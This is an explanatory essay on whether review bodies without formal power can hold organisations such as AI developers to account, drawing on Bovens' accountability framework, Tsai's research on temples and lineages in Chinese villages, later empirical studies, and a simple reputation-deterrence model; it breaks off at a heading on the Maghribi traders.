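# Can embedded and encompassing internal review bodies hold organisations to account?

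## What does it mean to hold an organisation to account without formal power?

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can judge that conduct and impose consequences. Companies and public agencies are accountable in this sense to courts, regulators, owners and voters, who all have some legal means of penalising them. Many organisations also have review bodies, which are teams, boards, offices or outside groups that examine an organisation's conduct and report a judgement on it, such as internal audit departments or hospital ethics committees. These bodies often have no authority to dismiss a chief executive, fine the company or stop a product. Without that authority, any restraint they exert depends chiefly on the people in charge wanting to keep the good opinion of those who judge them.

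The strength of that wish matters at AI developers, the companies that build large language models and similar systems, because much of the checking there is done by staff, advisers and outside testers with few formal powers. A study of Chinese villages offers useful terms for this problem. In *Solidary Groups, Informal Accountability, and Local Public Goods Provision in Rural China*, the political scientist Lily Tsai (2007) argued that local groups with no legal power over officials could still make them provide better public services if the groups were "embedding" and "encompassing".

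### Information, judgement and consequences

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than the way many writers use the word, which covers transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government in general. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor has to tell the forum what it did and, particularly when something has gone wrong, justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Accountability therefore consists of information (the account and the answers to questions), judgement and consequences.

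The definition excludes transparency, participation and some forms of control. A company that posts a safety report on its website is being transparent, but no particular forum has to read the report or can question the company about it. A public consultation before a decision is participation, since nobody has yet done anything to answer for. Laws and direct orders are forms of control, which is broader than accountability because it includes steering people in advance without asking them to explain anything. Bovens concedes that control and accountability are harder to separate in practice, because people who expect a forum to judge them often change their plans beforehand. A review body without formal powers depends heavily on people doing this.

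Scholars disagree about whether accountability needs sanctions. Bovens thinks sanctions must be possible, though not necessarily used, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. But he prefers the milder word "consequences", partly because of ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies. In many countries they cannot formally punish anyone, but they can still be very effective in getting wrongs put right.

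Accountability can be formal or informal, depending on what its consequences rest on. The consequences of formal accountability rest on law, contract or written authority, and include dismissal, fines and vetoes. For example, a delivery driver who dents a van has to tell the depot manager how it happened. The manager can question him, decide that he was careless and, if his contract allows it, dismiss him. The consequences of informal accountability rest on norms and standing, and include lost respect, trust and cooperation. Someone who leaves the kitchen of a shared house filthy also has to explain himself. His housemates cannot fine or evict him, but they can think less of him, stop lending him things and leave him out of the next meal.

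The same person can face both formal and informal consequences. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. Bovens counts the damage that the publicity did to her public image and career as a further, informal consequence.

A forum without formal power can also rely on the authority of the body it reports to. Audit offices and ombudsmen usually have little authority over the agencies they examine, but they report to a minister or a parliament that does. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability, or "accountability in the shadow of hierarchy". It lies between vertical accountability, where the forum has formal power over the actor, and horizontal accountability, where the actor gives its account voluntarily, usually out of a sense of moral obligation. A company's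 safety team can likewise draw on some of the directors' authority if its reports go to them, but not if they go only to the manager whose product it has criticised.

Without formal power, an organisation is also harder to hold to account than a person, because it can pay a fine but cannot feel ashamed. Decisions in large organisations pass through many committees and people, and those who began a policy have often left by the time it fails, so outsiders struggle to find out who did what. Bovens describes four ways to deal with this "problem of many hands". A forum can hold the organisation liable as a single body, blame the person at the top for everything, treat any member as answerable for the whole, or judge each person on their own part. Courts often take the first approach because it spares them the search for individuals. That approach is less open to a forum that can only give or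 withhold esteem, because a firm that loses its reputation with customers and investors mostly loses trade, and only particular people can feel the disapproval itself.

### Embedding and encompassing groups

Tsai's account, in her chapter of Odugbemi and Lee's *Accountability through Public Opinion* (2011), begins with moral standing as a reward for officials. Moral standing is the esteem that a group gives to members who meet its obligations and withdraws from those who do not. It is pleasant to have and can bring social and economic advancement. Citizens may also comply more readily with what the state asks of them when an official has it.

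People can reward an official in this way only if they and the official share some idea of good conduct, including at least the principle that contributing to the group deserves approval. They must also be able to find out who has contributed. Tsai adds that this has to be common knowledge, meaning that each member knows it and knows that the others know it. A church that asks for volunteers straight after the service, while the congregation is still in the room, makes it common knowledge who came forward.

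Tsai calls groups that meet these conditions solidary groups, whose members share moral obligations as well as interests. Her main Chinese examples are temple associations and lineages (groups of families that trace their descent to a common ancestor). Not every solidary group will hold an official to account, however, and her two terms describe the structure a group needs to do so.

A group is *embedding* if its members include the decision-makers, who therefore care what the group thinks of them. A group is *encompassing* if it is open to everyone affected by their decisions, which in Tsai's setting means everyone under the local government's jurisdiction. The parish church in nineteenth-century England was often both, since the whole parish could belong and local officials were likely to attend. An American watchdog group that monitors a town council may be encompassing without being embedding,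 since it can be open to the whole town but councillors are unlikely to join an organisation that exists to challenge them.

A lineage that covers only half a village has the opposite defect. An official who belongs to it has a strong reason to seek its approval, and he can win it by paving the lineage's street and neglecting the others. When the group covers the whole jurisdiction, this temptation disappears because, as Tsai puts it in *Lineages and Local Governance* (2012), the group's collective goods and public goods become the same thing.

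The watchdog group can still be useful. Tsai accepts that where elections work, a low opinion of officials can lead citizens to watch them more closely and then vote them out. An outside critic backed by formal accountability does not need the people it criticises to like it. Embedding matters most where those formal means are weak or missing, as they usually are for an advisory body inside a company.

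"Encompassing" is harder to apply to an AI company than "embedded". A village has roughly a few thousand residents at most, and a temple can admit them all. No group could enrol everyone affected by a widely used AI system, because they may live in any country and may never have heard of the company that built it. A review body at such a company can therefore be encompassing only to a degree, which depends on how many of the affected interests have a member or spokesman in it. Tsai herself doubted that the village arrangement would scale up to cities or nations.

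Two older ideas resemble Tsai's. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson described a ruler's "encompassing interest", which grows with the size of his stake in the society. A ruler who takes a third of any rise in national income as tax gains from spending another dollar on public goods as long as it raises that income by more than three dollars. If he took half, he would gain as long as it raised income by more than two dollars. Olson had already applied the idea to organised groups such as lobbies and unions in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). His entry *collective action* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (second edition, 2008) repeats the point that such groups tend to fight over shares of wealth at society's expense unless they are very encompassing. Unlike Tsai's officials, who respond to esteem, Olson's rulers respond to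 revenue and need nobody's respect.

In *Embedded Autonomy*, the sociologist Peter Evans (1995) attributed some states' success in building new industries to a civil service that was disciplined enough to resist private favours but had close ties to business. Officials needed the ties to get information, and the autonomy to avoid being bound by the interests of the firms they dealt with. In his original model, the ties were with industrial capital and excluded other groups, such as labour. In Tsai's terms, officials were embedded in a group that did not encompass the public.

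### Three meanings of "embedded"

The word "embedded" is confusing because people who write about oversight use it for at least three different arrangements. In Tsai's sense, leaders are embedded when they belong to the group that judges them. In a second sense, a review office is embedded when it sits inside the firm it examines, as an internal audit department does. In a third, an AI developer gives an outside assessor, called an *embedded evaluator*, a desk and access to staff, records or unreleased models.

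Only the first of these is embedding as Tsai means it, and the incentives in the other two can run the opposite way. Her village official wants the temple association's approval, whereas an auditor on the company's payroll, or an evaluator who hopes to be invited back, may come to want the approval of the people he is judging. Being close to the work helps him find things out, but it also exposes him to capture, where a review body comes to serve those it is meant to restrain.

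The arrangements can overlap. If a company's research director and its safety team come from the same small scientific community, and the director would hate to lose that community's respect, the team has some of the hold over him that a temple has over a village official. But this hold comes from the director's attachments, which an organisation chart would not show.

### Five questions for a review body

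AI developers have several kinds of review body. Safety teams are employees who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and advise on their release. They are close to the work, but the managers they advise may also control their budgets and careers. Ethics boards are panels of insiders, outsiders or both that advise on products and policies, and management can usually reject their advice. Board committees are made up of company directors. They are closer to formal power because a board can ordinarily replace the chief executive, though a committee may have only part of the board's authority. Trusts are legal bodies separate from the ordinary shareholders, and their trustees may have the right to appoint some of the directors. Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models, often under an agreement on what they may see and publish. A body's title doesn't reliably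 show whether it has formal power, because an ethics board may have a written veto and a trust's rights may be so narrow that it has to rely on persuasion.

Whether an arrangement succeeds also depends on the purpose of accountability. Bovens distinguishes three: to let citizens control those who govern them, to prevent abuse of power, and to help an organisation learn from its mistakes. An arrangement can serve one and fail another. A safety team that steadily improves a company's testing serves the third purpose well, even if it fails the second because it could never stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

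With that in mind, five questions can be put to any of these bodies.

1. *Do the decision-makers value its esteem?* The head of a large company also cares about investors, customers, rivals and the press. Bovens calls the similar position of public agencies the "problem of many eyes", since each forum applies its own standards, and an executive whom one of them condemns may find comfort in another. Tsai (2012), in *Accountability and Village Democratic Reforms*, makes a related point about villages, where officials with other political resources may simply decline to take part in informal institutions. Even a valued reputation restrains people only if losing it would cost more than they gain by misbehaving.

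2. *Whose interests does it include?* A committee that speaks for shareholders may be strict with management about money and indifferent to harm that falls on strangers. A staff body may defend the staff. As with the half-village lineage, the more effective such a group is, the further it may pull decisions away from the people it leaves out.

3. *What can it see?* Bovens asks of any forum meant to prevent abuse whether it has enough investigative power to uncover it. Villagers can see for themselves whether the road has been paved. Nobody outside an AI developer can examine an unreleased model unless the company lets them in, and a body that sees only what management selects is judging management's selection.

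4. *Who hears its findings?* A report that goes to one executive and stops there costs him little standing with anyone else. If it reaches the directors or a regulator, it may acquire formal force. If it reaches colleagues whose respect he wants, it may work through informal accountability instead. A confidentiality agreement can close off both routes.

5. *What happens when it is ignored?* The members might resign, refuse further cooperation, publish their objections or take them to somebody with authority. They need not do so often, since the possibility is what gives their judgement weight. If they can do none of these things, the company may keep a review office and go on exactly as it would have without one. Such a gap between an organisation's stated policies or offices and what it does in practice is known as decoupling.

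## Did embedded groups make Chinese village officials accountable?

Chinese village officials could easily neglect their duties when Tsai studied them, between 1999 and 2002. The state expected each village to build its own roads, schools and water supply, mainly with money that officials raised inside the village, and higher levels of government took little interest in the results. A village head and a Party secretary usually ran the village together. The village head led an elected village committee. The Party secretary, whom the township government generally appointed, led the local branch of the Communist Party and often had more power. Voters who discovered that a village head had drained the public funds could remove him from office, but they could not necessarily get the money back.

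Some villages nevertheless had paved roads and sound classrooms, while others that were no poorer did not. Tsai attributed part of the difference to the local groups that officials belonged to. Other researchers have since tested her explanation with data that follow villages over many years, and on the seizure of farmland, an outcome she did not study.

### How officials earned moral standing

The process Tsai describes starts with a shared obligation. One of her examples, in her chapter for Odugbemi and Lee, is West Gate, a village of about 3,900 people in the coastal province of Fujian. A temple council there runs religious festivals and community events as tributes to the village's guardian deities. Everyone is supposed to contribute, including the 12 village officials, who are from West Gate themselves.

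The council posts each donor's name and contribution on the temple wall. When the village rebuilt the temple, Party Secretary Sun was one of the top two donors. He gave 2,000 yuan, about as much as the average rural resident earned in a year. Anyone who visited the temple could see that he had given more than his share, and could assume that their neighbours had seen it too.

Villagers respect such officials in return, which is useful to the officials. The council head said the temple gave officials "half of the spotlight". Council members also persuaded villagers to attend government meetings and to grant rights of way for a drainage channel, and helped monitor a ban on firecrackers at festivals. Without the council's backing, officials would probably have had to argue with each household themselves.

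Tsai's argument has to explain why officials who want a temple community's respect would provide public services such as drains, rather than only give money to the temple. She reasons that the temple community and the village are the same people, so an official who neglects the village also fails the group whose respect he wants. West Gate is better evidence of rewards than of penalties, because Tsai describes officials there gaining respect and help but none losing them after letting services decline.

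### Temples, lineages and churches

Tsai tested the idea by comparing temples with other groups that also had strong loyalties but either did not have the officials as members (were not embedded) or were not open to the whole village (were not encompassing).

Churches were not embedded, because the state bars Party members from church activities. In South Bend, a village in the northern province of Hebei, almost everyone called themselves Christian and about a third of the village attended any given service. The church collected about 3,000 yuan a year in donations, more than the village government could raise in taxes. The Party secretary, who could not take part, complained to Tsai that villagers did not trust him because he never went to church, and that the church committee made all the important decisions. The village government organised no public services and spent its money on officials'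 wages, and many villagers evaded their taxes.

The people of South Bend clearly could cooperate but still lacked good local government, which suggests that trust among villagers is not enough to produce it. Tsai concludes that the village lacked it because its officials did not belong to the church. But churches also differed from temples in that the state regarded Christianity as foreign and potentially subversive, and that suspicion may itself have damaged relations between congregations and village governments.

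Lineages vary in how much of a village they cover, so they can help show how a group's coverage affects accountability. In Li Settlement, in the southern province of Jiangxi, a single lineage covered the whole village. Its officials worked from their own homes to avoid spending public money on an office, and they used personal connections to get a bank loan of 90,000 yuan (about $11,000) to pave the main road. Tsai (2007) reports in *Governance and Informal Institutions of Accountability*, the opening chapter of her book, that income per head in Li Settlement and a neighbouring village was only about half the national average, including money sent home by migrant workers.

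Pan Settlement, in Hebei, had three lineages, two of which had been rivals for decades. Each of the two accused the other of corruption and favouritism. Villagers from one lineage publicly berated officials from the other for enforcing birth control rules, although they knew that the rules came from the central government. Village officials could not organise projects as large as those in neighbouring villages.

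| Group | Do officials belong? | Does it cover the village? | Tsai's example | Public services in her survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple association | Yes | Yes | West Gate | Better |
| Village-wide lineage | Yes | Yes | Li Settlement | Better |
| Sub-village lineage | Yes | No | Pan Settlement | No better |
| Church | No | Usually | South Bend | No better |

### What the survey found

The survey results in the table come from 316 villages, which Tsai sampled at random from eight counties in the provinces of Shanxi, Hebei, Jiangxi and Fujian. She used six measures of public services: the village government's spending on public projects per head in 2000, the share of classrooms usable in the rain, the newness of the school building, and whether the village had paved roads, paved paths and running water.

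She estimated that an otherwise average village invested 99 yuan per head if it had a temple manager and 61 yuan if it did not. The chance of a paved road was 59 percent with a temple manager and 49 percent without one. The gap was larger for villages with a single working ancestral hall, where a lineage honours its forebears. She took a single hall as the sign of a village-wide lineage. Villages with a single hall invested 132 yuan per head, twice as much as villages with no hall, and had a 75 percent chance of a paved road, against 49 percent for the rest.

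Tsai found little support for most of the obvious alternative explanations. Income per head, government assets and tax revenue showed no significant positive effect on public services. Services were not consistently better in villages whose officials were Party members or had performance contracts with their superiors. In villages that had gone further in carrying out elections, the effects were very small and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

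These results are all correlations across villages at about the same time. People in a village who had long been good at organising themselves might build a temple and also demand a road, without the temple having any influence on officials. Temples and churches both need organisation, so the contrast between them makes this explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out. A better test would follow the same villages for years and see what changed.

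### Temples before and after elections

One such test, *Making Democracy Work* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2017), uses village records from 1986 to 2005 from a nearly nationally representative sample. China introduced village elections during that period, mostly in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and higher levels of government decided when each place would start. The study could therefore compare villages with and without temples by how much their public spending changed when elections began.

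Elections raised spending by 403,700 yuan more in villages with temples than in villages without them, where the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. To check whether temples mattered only as places to hold meetings, the study also looked at schools, which serve the same purpose. Having a school made no difference to the effect of elections. Voting procedures were about as good in villages with temples as in those without.

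The figures from before elections are harder to reconcile with Tsai's account, because villages with and without temples then spent similarly little on public goods. If the respect of a temple community were enough to make officials provide these goods, the temple villages should already have been spending more. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues conclude that elections and such community organisation are complements, so each works better with the other, whereas Tsai had presented solidary groups as a substitute for weak formal institutions. Her data are not enough to settle the question, because most villages had introduced elections well before her survey. The officials in her temple villages may have cared about their standing partly because they, or their allies, had to stand for election.

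One weakness of this test is that the paper counts a village as having a temple if it had one at any point between 1986 and 2005, and villagers built or rebuilt most of these temples during the 1980s and 1990s. Some of these villages may therefore have had no working temple before their first election. This matters little for the paper's own argument, which treats a temple as a sign of a much older habit of cooperation and shows that villages with temples today tend to be in counties that had temples in 1820. It matters more for Tsai's mechanism, which requires a physical temple with a wall on which to post the donors' names.

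It is also unclear how the temples helped. Villagers' own payments, not government transfers, funded all of the additional spending. Temple communities may have watched elected officials more closely, or their members may simply have been more willing to pay.

### Raising money and spending it honestly

Paying for a village road involves two separate problems. Suppose a village of 300 households wants a road that costs 30,000 yuan, or 100 yuan per household. An official first has to collect the money, although every household would prefer the others to pay, which is a collective action problem. Then somebody has to make sure that he spends it on the road and not on banquets, which is the accountability problem. Tsai's argument is mainly about accountability, but we can't tell from the number of paved roads which problem a group has solved.

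Xu and Yao (2014), in *Informal Institutions, Collective Action, and Public Investment in Rural China*, tried to separate them. They followed 220 villages from 1986 to 2005 and examined what happened when the elected village head came from one of the village's two largest clans (they use "clan" and "lineage" interchangeably). Because they compared different heads of the same village, permanent differences between villages, such as soil, distance from a city or local custom, could not explain the results.

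Public investment was more than 35 percent higher under village heads from the two largest clans than under other heads. The difference was greater where the clans had maintained a lineage hall since before elections began, which suggests that a clan's organisation mattered as well as its size. Investment was also considerably higher under party secretaries from these clans.

Xu and Yao then looked at where the money came from and how much of it officials spent on themselves. Villagers paid more in levies when the village head came from a large clan. Village committees had few means of forcing people to pay, so Xu and Yao infer that the clans helped to secure villagers' cooperation. They measured officials' spending on themselves by administrative costs, which mostly covered consumption by the head and his associates and could also hide embezzlement. These costs should have fallen if large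 clans were restraining their members in office, but Xu and Yao found no evidence that they did.

The results suggest that the clan made it easier for a head to raise money, but there is little sign that it made him spend it more carefully. That is, his relatives helped him collect the 30,000 yuan but did not stop the banquets.

But administrative costs are only a rough measure of accountability. A head who collected much more money but spent no more on himself may have been under some restraint, since he could have stolen more. His clan may also have tolerated the banquets as long as he built the road. Xu and Yao say that they cannot entirely rule out accountability. Tsai also predicted part of what they found, because she expected respected officials to get villagers to cooperate more easily.

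These clans also differ from the groups Tsai had in mind. A large clan might make up only 30 percent of a village, so it is embedding without being encompassing, and she would expect its officials to favour their relatives. Total investment would not reveal this favouritism, because it measures how much a village spent but not who benefited.

The comparison within villages is stronger evidence of cause and effect than Tsai's survey, but voters might pick a head from a large clan just when they want a new road. To address this, Xu and Yao checked their main results with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, such as candidates who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost. They also judged two other explanations unlikely: that heads from large clans were simply more able, and that improving elections had brought both more such heads and more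 spending.

### When the group's leaders become the officials

Officials and villagers both have some reason to want roads and schools, but their interests can conflict over land. Only county governments and higher authorities can legally take farmland for development, and they typically auction it for about ten times what they paid the farmers. In 2012, sales of land-use rights brought in 4.2 trillion yuan, or about $680 billion. Village officials negotiate over the compensation and have to persuade their neighbours to accept it, and some of them take kickbacks.

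In *Elite Capture*, Mattingly (2016) asked whether strong lineages protect villagers in these deals. He compared two villages in the same prefecture of eastern Guangdong with similar incomes, schooling and distance from the city. Both had lineage groups and an annual religious festival, and neither had competitive elections.

In Peng Village, the village head was also the unofficial leader of the dominant lineage. Even before he took office, people had gone to him for advice on weddings and to settle disputes. In 2009 he and the Party secretary handed about 30 plots of farmland to an entrepreneur from a nearby city, probably illegally. They first persuaded the heads of the big families, who helped persuade the smaller ones. Almost every family then paid the officials a deposit of several thousand dollars for a promised apartment, and many farmers spent most of their savings on it. Nobody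 ever built the apartments, and the leaders fled to the nearby township.

In Headwater, a few miles away, the most influential men in the lineage had stayed out of village government. They bargained with it on their neighbours' behalf and raised money for a festival and for small payments to the poor and the retired. The village officials had little prestige of their own. Headwater lies on a main road, which might have made its land attractive to developers, but its officials had not requisitioned any. They also knew that lineages half an hour's drive away had forced a Party secretary and village committee to flee during violent protests over land.

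The two villages illustrate the explanation but are not enough to establish it, especially as Mattingly chose Headwater because it was unusual. To test whether villagers defer to lineage leaders, he ran an experiment in a southern municipality that had announced plans to redevelop dozens of villages. Interviewers asked residents to suppose that somebody in their village had said the plan would benefit them and that everyone should support it. They randomly attributed the remark to an ordinary villager, a lineage elder or a village official. Residents were 16 percentage points more likely to express confidence in the remark when it came from the elder than when it came from the ordinary villager. They were also nine points more likely to do so when it came from the elder than when it came from the official, but this difference was not statistically significant.

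Mattingly assigned the speakers at random, so the gap between responses to the elder and to the ordinary villager is a causal effect. It appeared even though lineages were fairly weak in the area and the elder was hypothetical. But Mattingly measured what people said about an imaginary endorsement, and nobody in the experiment gave up any land.

For actual seizures, Mattingly used a national survey from 2005 and estimated this equation:

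*y* = α + β*x* + μ*z* + γ*W* + θ + ε

Here *y* is 1 if a village had a land seizure under its current leaders and 0 otherwise. The variable *z* is 1 if the village has an active lineage, and *x* is 1 if a leader of that lineage also holds village office. *W* stands for other village characteristics, such as distance from the county seat, roughness of terrain and wealth (measured by how brightly the village was lit at night), θ for differences between provinces, and ε for everything left over. The number of interest is β. Among villages with an active lineage, it is the difference in the chance of a seizure between those where lineage leaders hold office and those where they do not.

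Without controls, the equation implies that there was a seizure in about 15 percent of villages with no active lineage, 6 percent of villages with an active lineage whose leaders stayed out of office, and 22 percent of villages where lineage leaders held office. The difference between the last two figures, 16 percentage points, is β. It was 14 points with the controls, and between 19 and 22 points when Mattingly counted only lineages with an ancestral hall or a written family history.

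The contrast between 6 and 22 percent is the main result. The gap between 6 and 15 percent would suggest that an independent lineage is also better than none, but the evidence for that is much weaker. This gap was only marginally significant before the full controls were added, and with them it shrank to about three points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in Mattingly's data.

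These are correlations too, as Mattingly acknowledges. Perhaps some villages were more entrepreneurial, and so had both ambitious lineage leaders and more land deals. To check, he looked at seizures from before the current leaders came to office, which those leaders could not have caused. If some fixed feature of the villages were responsible, villages with lineage leaders in office should have had more seizures in the earlier period as well, but they did not. This check does not rule out something that changed at about the same time, such as a city spreading towards the village just as a lineage leader took office.

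Villagers seem to have objected more to land seizures when a lineage leader held office. Among villages where land had been seized, people reported a collective petition in 38 percent of those with a lineage leader in office and 7 percent of those without. The survey did not record what the petitions were about, so some may have concerned other grievances. But land seizures in general were associated with higher employment and incomes, while those under lineage leaders were not, which fits Mattingly's view that villagers were getting worse deals from these leaders.

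### Small favours and one large windfall

Mattingly compares village life to a repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain why a lineage leader might build a road one year and sell his neighbours' land the next. In this game, each player would gain by cheating in any single round, but both do better in the long run if neither cheats. They can sustain cooperation with a "grim trigger" strategy, in which each cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Village budgets suit this strategy because they recur every year, the amounts are modest and predictable, and a leader who cheats on one budget loses his neighbours' cooperation on all later ones.

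A land deal is different because it involves much more money and may come only once. The average village spent about $15,000 a year on public goods, while one acre of seized land could bring local governments roughly ten times that. The leader also knows more about the deal than his neighbours do, so they keep trusting him while he negotiates and find out only after he has his share. They can then withdraw their respect, as the people of Peng presumably did, but that is too late to protect them.

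This explanation is plausible, but Mattingly did not test it directly by varying the size of the prize and observing when leaders gave in. He has evidence that the kind of group associated with better services in Tsai's survey was associated with more land seizures in his, at least when the group's leaders were in office.

That last condition reveals a gap in the idea of embedding, because Tsai asked whether officials belonged to a group but not what position they held in it. In West Gate, officials were ordinary members of the temple. They stayed out of its leadership because the Party discouraged "superstitious" activities, so the people who ran the temple council could judge them from outside the government. In Peng, the lineage looked to the village head himself for guidance. His relatives could still judge him, but they would normally have asked him what to think. The equivalent in a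 company would be a chief executive who also chaired its ethics board.

Peng also shows that wide membership is not enough. A single lineage dominated the village, making it more like Li Settlement than divided Pan Settlement, yet its leaders still took most of many families' savings. Mattingly concludes that such groups cannot replace formal accountability. Their leaders restrain officials best when they remain independent enough to organise against those officials, as in Headwater. He argues that when the state brings these leaders into government, it often uses villagers' trust in them to win support for its plans, even though the move looks like giving villagers a voice.

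### One ruling clan or two

Mattingly's results don't settle whether lineage leaders in office always do harm. In a 2022 working paper, *Social Embeddedness, Power Balance, and Rural Governance in China*, Cai, Zhang and Zhao argue that the harm depends on whether these leaders have a rival. A village has both a head and a Party secretary, who can come from the same large clan or from two different ones. The paper compares both arrangements with villages where no clan was strong enough to dominate, using four rounds of surveys from 2005 to 2016 that covered 3,039 rural households.

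For land, the measure was the compensation a household received divided by the county government's minimum for a plot of that size. Relative to the comparison villages, this ratio was 0.87 higher where two large clans shared power and 1.91 lower where one large clan held both offices. So if the official minimum for a plot was 10,000 yuan, a family could expect about 8,700 yuan more under two clans, or 19,100 yuan less under one, than a similar family in a comparison village. Fewer than 14 percent of households in each survey round had lost land, so these estimates rest on a fairly small part of the sample.

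Total spending on public goods can be misleading. Investment per head was higher under both arrangements, by 420 yuan with two clans and 390 yuan with one. But under a single clan, the share of village spending that went on administrative costs was also nine percentage points higher. In a survey, households chose which of five projects, from roads to clinics, they would most like if the village had 50,000 yuan to spend. Villages with a single ruling clan were 27 percentage points less likely to have invested in the most popular choice. Neither measure changed significantly where two clans shared power.

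These results help explain how Tsai's and Mattingly's findings can both be right. A strong clan can get more built while its leaders spend more on themselves and ignore what people want. Cai and colleagues also report that Xu and Yao found public spending was highest where the head and the secretary came from different large clans.

The authors think that a single ruling clan gets away with more because it can keep opposition small. After land seizures, villages under one clan had more petitions with at least a handful of signatories, but no significant increase in those with more than 30. In villages under two clans, petitions of every size became more common. Officials from a single ruling clan also seem to have bought some people off. They gave out less in farm subsidies overall, but more to households that had lost land. This was a cheap way to keep people quiet, since in 2008 subsidies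 averaged 367 yuan per *mu* (about a sixth of an acre), compared with 22,118 yuan per *mu* for land compensation.

Officials could also gain by serving township governments, which set their pay in 94 percent of the villages surveyed in 2008. Where a single clan ruled, officials who had carried out land seizures at low cost tended to receive higher pay and bonuses, and they thought that doing so improved their chances of promotion. Cai and colleagues found no such pattern where two clans shared power. An official who belongs to a close community may therefore still work for those who pay him, and his place in the community makes him more useful to them.

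The results partly conflict with Tsai's claim about encompassing groups. In a village where everyone belongs to one lineage, the head and the secretary will usually both come from it. Tsai would expect that village to do well, while Cai and colleagues would expect it to do badly. The conflict is only partial because many of their single-clan villages presumably also contained other clans, whose members may have borne some of the damage, as they would in one of Tsai's divided villages. Cai and colleagues could not check this because they did not know which clan each household belonged to.

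Their evidence is observational, like most of the rest. They compared the same villages over time and also used the clans of officials' spouses to predict who held power. This second method assumes that a spouse's clan affects village government only through the official, which is debatable because in-laws have interests too. The finding on compensation held up in that test, although its data came from a single survey round. The journal version is Cai, Zhang and Zhao (2024), *Social embeddedness, power balance, and local governance in China*.

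China has since moved towards the arrangement they warn against. A central government plan for 2018 to 2022 encouraged Party secretaries to also stand for election as village head. In a village with one strong clan, the same person could then lead the clan and hold both offices.

### Chiefs and other local leaders outside China

The closest parallels outside China are with traditional chiefs in Africa, who also combine social authority with influence over government. Kate Baldwin's research on Zambia is the most similar to Tsai's. As Mattingly summarises it, voters there tend to back the politicians their chief endorses, because they correctly expect politicians with ties to chiefs to provide more public goods. According to Cai and colleagues, Baldwin thinks chiefs help because they expect to be around longer than politicians do, and so have a greater stake in local development.

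Daron Acemoglu, Tristan Reed and James Robinson reached a more negative conclusion about Sierra Leone, where chiefs used their hold over local civil society to control politics and development. But chieftaincies with more ruling families, and so more possible rivals for the chief's position, developed better. Cai and colleagues later found much the same pattern in Chinese villages with two strong clans. Similarly, Cesi Cruz, Julien Labonne and Pablo Querubin found that villages in the Philippines with more fragmented social networks had more political competition and more public goods.

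Lauren Honig's work on land in Senegal matches Mattingly's contrast between Headwater and Peng. She found that the chiefs who protected people from confiscation were those whose power did not depend on the state.

The comparison with chiefs is limited because a chief's authority doesn't depend on a temple council's approval, and being a chief is different from being an official who happens to belong to a village group. The African studies are therefore better evidence on whether local leaders need rivals and independence than on whether ordinary membership of a group restrains an official. Rikhil Bhavnani and Alexander Lee came closer to the question of membership by studying bureaucrats with local roots in India. These officials improved public goods, but mainly where literacy and newspaper circulation were higher.

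## When is the threat of a lost reputation enough to change behaviour?

If Mattingly is right about the land deals, the threat of a lost reputation no longer deters misbehaviour once the gain from it is large enough. A simple game theory model shows how large that gain has to be.

### The basic condition

Suppose a decision-maker can break a rule once and immediately gain an amount *G*. The people whose opinion he values find out with probability *p*. If they do, he loses *R* in every later period, in the form of trust, help or business. He gives less weight to later losses, multiplying a loss one period away by *d* (a number between 0 and 1), a loss two periods away by *d*², and so on. If *d* is 0.9, losing 10 next period matters as much to him as losing 9 now.

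When people find out, his total loss in today's terms is

*dR* + *d*²*R* + *d*³*R* + … = *dR*/(1 − *d*)

They may not find out, so the loss he expects is *p* times this amount. Keeping to the rule therefore pays when

*G* ≤ *p* × *dR*/(1 − *d*)

If *R* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, the full loss is 9/0.1, or 90. If the probability *p* that he is found out is 0.5, he expects to lose 45, which is enough to deter him from a gain of 30 but not from one of 60. If *p* rises to 0.8, the expected loss is 72, which is enough to deter him from the gain of 60 as well. No value of *p* would deter him from a gain of 300, because he would lose only 90 even if he were certain to be found out.

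The result depends heavily on *d*. If *d* falls to 0.7, the full loss drops from 90 to about 23, and even certain exposure would not deter a gain of 30.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the formula rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the decision-maker has one chance to misbehave, knows all the quantities and cares only about the balance of gains and losses. It also assumes that people find out either at once or not at all, never forgive him and never blame him wrongly.

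The last two assumptions matter a lot. If people forget after three periods, the full loss is only 9 + 8.1 + 7.29, or about 24. False accusations also weaken the threat, because someone who may lose his reputation even if he behaves well has less reason to protect it. If an honest person faces the same loss with probability *q*, *p* in the formula becomes *p* − *q*. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2, the largest gain the threat can deter falls from 45 to 27.

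### What a review body can change

A review body without the power to punish can still affect the terms of this calculation. At the table's starting values of *R* = 10, *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, the threat deters any gain up to 45.

| Change | Term | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The body gets access to staff, records or unreleased models | Raises *p* | At *p* = 0.8, the limit rises from 45 to 72 |
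| It can publish to people whose opinion matters | Raises *R* | If *R* doubles to 20, the limit rises from 45 to 90 |
| It can delay a decision | Lowers *G* | A gain of 60 that shrinks to 40 falls below the limit of 45 |
| The decision-maker expects to leave soon | Lowers *d* | At *d* = 0.7, the limit falls from 45 to about 12 |

Access raises *p*, the chance that the people who matter learn of the breach, only if the findings get out. If an assessor finds nine faults in ten but can report only a third of those, *p* is 0.3, which is lower than the 0.5 in the example.

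A reviewer's right to delay a release works when much of the gain from misconduct comes from speed. A company might expect to earn 60 from releasing a product before its rival, but only 40 if a reviewer can hold the release back for three months. The right to delay reduces the gain from misconduct without making it any more shameful.

Short tenure weakens the threat of a lost reputation because the decision-maker may leave before he suffers the loss. The discount factor, *d*, can include his chance of staying. Someone who multiplies next year's losses by 0.95 and has a 95 percent chance of staying has a *d* of about 0.9. If his chance of staying falls to 74 percent, *d* falls to about 0.7. Short tenure matters less if his reputation follows him to the next job, as a scientist's standing among other scientists usually does.

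### The Maghribi traders

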